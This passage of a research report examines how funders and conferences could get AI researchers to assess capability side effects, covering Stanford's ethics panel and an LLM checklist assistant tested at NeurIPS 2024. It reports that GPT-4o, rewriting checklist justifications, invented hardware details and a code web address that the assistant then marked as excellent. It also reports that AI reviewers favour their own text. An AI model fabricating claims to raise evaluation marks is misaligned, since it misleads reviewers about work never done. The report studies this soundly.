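A conference could make the conflict visible by asking authors about importance and risk together. Su and colleagues discuss comments on the ranking experiment by Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang, who suggest that authors rate their papers on several scales, such as novelty, rigour and long-term impact. A conference could add a scale for capability side effects. An author who ranks a paper first for long-term impact and last for side effects may have a good explanation, and the conference could ask for it.

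### Whether these findings apply to side effects

The median NeurIPS author overestimated their paper's chance of acceptance almost threefold, but authors' reports of side effects could be off by a different amount or in a different direction.

Optimism about a paper may lead its authors to overstate its side effects. Someone who expects reviewers to love a method may also expect every laboratory to use it, though most will probably never try it. If authors overrated their chances of acceptance because they knew too little about competing papers, they may also forget how many competing methods a laboratory can choose from. An author who regards faster AI progress as a benefit has no motive to play down a paper's contribution to it.

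Some errors in authors' forecasts of acceptance were unavoidable, because acceptance depends on a few reviewers who often disagree. At NeurIPS 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same 10 per cent of submissions and reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them. A question about benchmark scores would not have this problem, because authors can measure part of a capability side effect on benchmarks before they submit.

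But in other ways the surveys' task was easier than a real self-assessment. NeurIPS authors knew how many papers the conference usually accepts, but nobody can tell a safety researcher what share of similar papers had a large effect on capabilities. NeurIPS authors also learned the outcome four months after the deadline and could do better next time, while an author who underestimates a side effect may never find out.

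The survey answers were also private and had no effect on the authors' papers. An impact statement is public, and a safety researcher who admits to a large side effect may lose funding or the respect of colleagues. Safety researchers therefore have more reason to understate the effect than anyone had to exaggerate in the surveys. Researchers who consider faster progress harmful seem more likely to understate their contribution to it than to overstate it, especially when they forecast what other people will do with their work. These experiments don't show how large the understatement would be.

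A direct test would not be hard to design. A conference could select several hundred safety papers and ask each paper's authors how likely it is that, within three years, the developer of a large model will report using their method. Outside experts could answer the same question, which would show whether the authors' knowledge outweighs their bias. The test would miss uses that companies keep secret, and it would take years. Benjamin and colleagues began looking for trials in 2013 and did not finish collecting the main results of about a hundred until 2019.

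## Outside help: Stanford's ethics panel and an AI checklist assistant

Authors often misjudge their own work, so it may help if someone else questions their judgement. Stanford University has used a panel of academics for this since 2020, and researchers tried a language model at NeurIPS in 2024. In both cases, authors write first and receive comments afterwards.

### Stanford's panel

US universities have boards that vet research on human subjects, but under federal rules they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can ask whether a study pays its participants fairly, but not whether the finished algorithm will put other people out of work. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review to consider these wider effects. Its four chairs come from computer science, political science, biomedical ethics and philosophy.

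The main partner of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to researchers at the university. Applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. In its instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the review asks them to describe each risk, name a principle for reducing it, and explain how the project's design will follow that principle. In one example, employers or authoritarian governments might use a new sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that people should control the sensors that observe them, so the researchers commit to running the algorithm on the user's device and keeping the data there.

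HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. According to Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel then exchanges comments with the researchers over one to two weeks. The panel, described in the instructions as "a coach, not a reviewer", may raise risks the researchers missed, suggest collaborators or propose further precautions. The researchers reply in writing, often with specific commitments, and HAI releases the money once the panel has made its recommendation. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

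Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, describes how the review worked for a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. From the examples in the review's template, the team realised that someone could use its tool to develop poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel asked for stronger measures, because the tool would attract malicious users. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. In response, the panel developed its own framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

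Prunkl and colleagues point out that most funders ask mainly about public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to name harms. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme was an exception. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants listed the ethical issues in their proposals and outside experts screened many of them before the programme funded them.

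### How much the panel changed

The pilot began in spring 2020 and covered 41 proposals that HAI had recommended for funding. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse, and unrepresentative data. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist among the chairs, and his colleagues then surveyed and interviewed the researchers. They found that 58 per cent thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

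These percentages come from a small group. Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent who reported an influence, and 87 to 100 per cent for the share willing to return. Both intervals fit a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence.

The outcomes are also self-reported, like the impact statements the review is meant to improve on. The researchers were answering people who had just helped decide whether to fund them and who had an interest in the programme's success. "Influenced the design" could mean a new experiment or a sentence about recruiting more varied participants. A stronger test would compare the original proposals with the research teams carried out, as Nishi and colleagues did for papers that conference reviewers had flagged. They found changes to methods or procedures in only 17 per cent of cases.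 That is far below 58 per cent, but the two figures measure different things.

The programme has grown since the pilot. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million. The Stanford Daily reports that people outside the grant process have also asked it for advice, and that it has begun expanding into other areas of engineering and technology.

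Stanford's ethics panel was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required a one-page statement with each proposal by 18 August, for about 25 grants of up to $75,000. HAI lists the panel's recommendation among its selection criteria but doesn't say how much weight it carries. Applicants may therefore worry that admitting a serious risk will lose them the grant, even if the panel sees its role as coaching. But they also know that the panel may find a risk they leave out, which gives them a reason to be frank that most NeurIPS authors don't have.

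### Before the research or after it

A team that has not started can still choose another method, add a test or drop part of the project. By the time it submits a paper, it has spent its money and finished its experiments, so the wording is the easiest thing to change. Asking a team early may also reduce motivated reasoning. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, having to justify a judgement helped only people who knew beforehand that they would have to.

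The disadvantage of asking early is that authors know less. Before its project starts, the hypothetical team from the beginning of this report doesn't know that checking each step will add seven points in mathematics. It can only forecast this side effect, and authors' forecasts about their own projects are often poor. At submission, the team can measure the gain but can do little about it beyond deciding what to release.

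A funder could avoid this problem by asking for a commitment instead of a forecast. Before receiving the money, the team would name its general benchmarks and its control, and promise to publish the results whatever they were. The panel might also ask why the team wanted to try step checking before the uncertainty method, which seemed less likely to advance capabilities. That question is useful at the proposal stage, but by the time the paper is submitted it is mostly a criticism.

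Someone would have to check that the team kept its promise. HAI requires a final report within thirty days of a project's end, covering findings, impact, future plans and publications. The 2026 call includes no requirement that the report also cover the commitments made to the panel. Adding one would take little work and provide better evidence about the programme than another survey.

### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist

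In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a much cheaper kind of help. They recruited volunteers through the NeurIPS blog shortly before the 2024 deadline and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, check the volunteers' paper checklists. For each of the fifteen questions, the model received the paper, the authors' answer and justification, and the conference's guidelines. It returned suggestions and a rating, which authors saw as green (no significant concerns) or orange (needs improvement). Reviewers did not see the results, so authors could try the assistant without hurting their paper's chances.

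The assistant received 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers, but only 63 people answered the survey afterwards. About 70 per cent of them found it useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. The share with a positive view of its usefulness was about 20 percentage points lower after they tried it than before. People who disliked the assistant may have been less likely to answer the survey.

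Most of the planned changes were small. Of the 35 responses that described any, 14 mentioned better justifications on the checklist, with more detail or references to sections of the paper. Six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing, and two mentioned correcting a wrong answer. Forty papers went through the assistant twice, and more than half of the justifications that authors rewrote at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of impacts, or only found a sentence already in the paper to point to.

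Authors also reported many errors. Of 52 responses that described problems, 20 called the assistant inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. It often asked for material that authors said was already in the paper. In one case it mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up. In another, the word "interpretability" led it to assume the study had human subjects. Some of these errors may be less common with today's models, which are much stronger than GPT-4.

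The marks were of little use as warnings, because every submission got orange on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. Goldberg and colleagues also ran the assistant several times on the same papers, and on 14 questions the marks varied significantly less between runs than between papers. They found no such difference on the question about the NeurIPS code of ethics, so an author could learn little about the paper from that mark.

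### Better marks for invented answers

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise their marks without changing the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite only the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, for up to three rounds. The average mark rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original answer, and made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, although it had the paper to check them against.

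An author whose work has a capability side effect could do the same by writing, "We compared the model with a control on general benchmarks and found no meaningful change." If the assistant accepts this without checking the paper for the comparison, the author gets a good mark for an experiment that nobody ran. The author might not intend to deceive anyone. A busy team could ask a language model to improve its checklist answers, see that the marks have gone up, and submit the new answers without reading them closely.

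Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a conference should not rely on such a tool without human oversight. It does less damage as a private aid, because an author gains nothing by fooling it.

### Whether an AI system is a less interested judge

A language model has no career to advance and gains nothing if a paper is accepted, so it should lack the author's main motives for playing down a side effect. However, it can have its own biases.

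A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models acting as judges prefer text they wrote themselves. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and adds that the preference may arise because the text is familiar to the model. Many authors now write with the help of language models, and if the same model drafts an impact statement and then checks it, the statement may get a better mark than it deserves. Using a model from another company for the check would probably help, though it may not be enough. Leysen and colleagues also cite a study in which AI reviewers rated papers written by language models above those written by people, and later work on real conference reviews, where a similar leniency disappeared once the researchers took the papers' quality into account.

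An AI reader may also penalize a paper for limitations its author admits. Leysen and colleagues cite research showing that AI reviews are far more likely than human reviews to repeat the limitations authors admit. An author who reports a seven-point gain in mathematics might then see it listed as a weakness, while one who never measured it would avoid that criticism. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations, but a model may not follow that instruction reliably.

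Leysen and colleagues tested directly whether candour lowers a paper's ratings, though they studied the disclosure of AI use, not of risks. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. Six AI systems reviewed the different versions. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, mentioning help with writing, code or research didn't significantly change any system's ratings. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step.

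To find out whether such differences matter, they simulated a conference at which a single AI system makes every decision. For the systems with a significant effect, disclosing in one accepted paper that an agent had done much of the work raised that paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points, beyond the changes caused by reviewing it again. The effect would probably be smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers.

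These results may not carry over to capability side effects. A reviewer could reasonably infer from heavy use of AI that the authors checked their work less carefully, but a side effect on capabilities does not make a paper's results less reliable. The side effect could even raise the paper's rating. One reviewer of the GPT-3 paper listed the many advances it was expected to lead to among its strengths.

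The same method could settle the question. Researchers could prepare two versions of each paper, identical except that one includes a sentence reporting a gain on general benchmarks. If six AI systems each reviewed both versions of 150 papers twice, that would take 3,600 reviews. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review, so the experiment would cost about $210. Testing human reviewers the same way would be much harder, but it would matter more as long as people make the final decisions.

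AI systems also disagree with one another. When the 150 papers were accompanied by a statement that the authors had used no AI, one system's average rating was 3.95 out of 10 and another's was 8.43. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair. A conference that used a single system would be adopting that system's standards, and an author who could choose among several could keep the most favorable answer.

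### Cost, independence and knowledge of the work

Reviewing 9,000 papers once with AI would cost about $520, at 5.8 cents each. The Stanford panel has handled roughly 35 proposals a year, so at that rate it would need more than 250 years to review as many. Panel review makes more sense for grants. The proposals the panel had reviewed by 2024 were worth about $420,000 each on average, so a few hours of several professors' time would add little to the cost. That time is harder to justify for a $75,000 seed grant. Stanford HAI suggests that the National Science Foundation could save time by adding one or two suitable experts to its existing review panels.

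Neither kind of help is fully independent. The panel's members gain nothing from a particular paper, but they work at the same university as the applicants and may need their goodwill later. HAI also wants the projects to go ahead, since it has already chosen them on merit. The NeurIPS assistant did not depend on researchers' goodwill, but it ran on a model from OpenAI, a company that profits from more capable AI. There is no evidence that this affected its comments. Still, if a conference asked about capability side effects, it would have a reason to use models from several developers.

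Unlike the assistant, the panel can ask questions. If the team's answer is vague, a panellist can ask who else has requested the code, which no reader could learn from the paper. The assistant had only the text, without figures, tables or linked code, and read no more than the first 15,000 words of a long paper. But it received finished papers with results, whereas the panel sees only plans. Neither has access to other laboratories' unpublished work, so neither can estimate a project's counterfactual contribution much better than the authors can.

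### Neither asked about general capability gains

The instructions for the Stanford statement list four common kinds of risk: unrepresentative data, design by too narrow a range of people, misuse, and harm to particular groups. Applicants may add others, and the prompt to think about what happens after the research "leaves the lab" is broad enough to include faster AI progress. But the 2024 letter does not list it among the risks that came up most often in HAI projects.

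| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the AI tool | 34% |
| Leaving out affected communities | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

The letter lists only the most common risks, so faster progress may have come up in a few projects, though it would not be surprising if this was rare. According to the letter, the panel has found it more productive to examine a technology in a specific context, such as a hospital or a school, than on its own. This works well for a tool that diagnoses cancer, because panellists can ask what an insurance company would do with the result. A general-purpose training method has no such setting, and its effect on capabilities is the sum of small effects in many places.

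HAI also has a reason not to treat capability gains as a risk. In its 2026 call, it gives preference to research on new technologies inspired by human intelligence and lists new learning methods as a possible topic. A proposal for a better general training method could therefore earn credit for capability gains that might worry a safety researcher.

The NeurIPS assistant was even less likely to raise the subject, because its instructions included the conference's guidelines, which don't require papers on generic algorithms to discuss remote harms. Goldberg and colleagues print its comments on an earlier paper that Ullah had worked on, about a collection of image datasets for training models to learn from few examples. The authors had written that the work had no negative impacts and could "foster progress" in two areas of machine learning. The assistant correctly pointed out that they had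 discussed only benefits. It suggested considering biased training, privacy and the environmental impact of computing, but not whether the progress itself might have a drawback.

Both the panel and the assistant could easily ask whether a project advances capabilities. The assistant would need one more sentence in its guidelines, telling it to look for a measured effect on general capabilities and to quote the passage that reports it. The quotation would also make an invented answer easier to catch. Stanford could add advancing capabilities to its instructions as a fifth kind of risk, and give the choice of benchmarks and a control as the example of a commitment. The panel would then need at least one member who knows how AI companies adopt new training methods, because a philosopher or a sociologist could hardly judge whether the team's answer was realistic.
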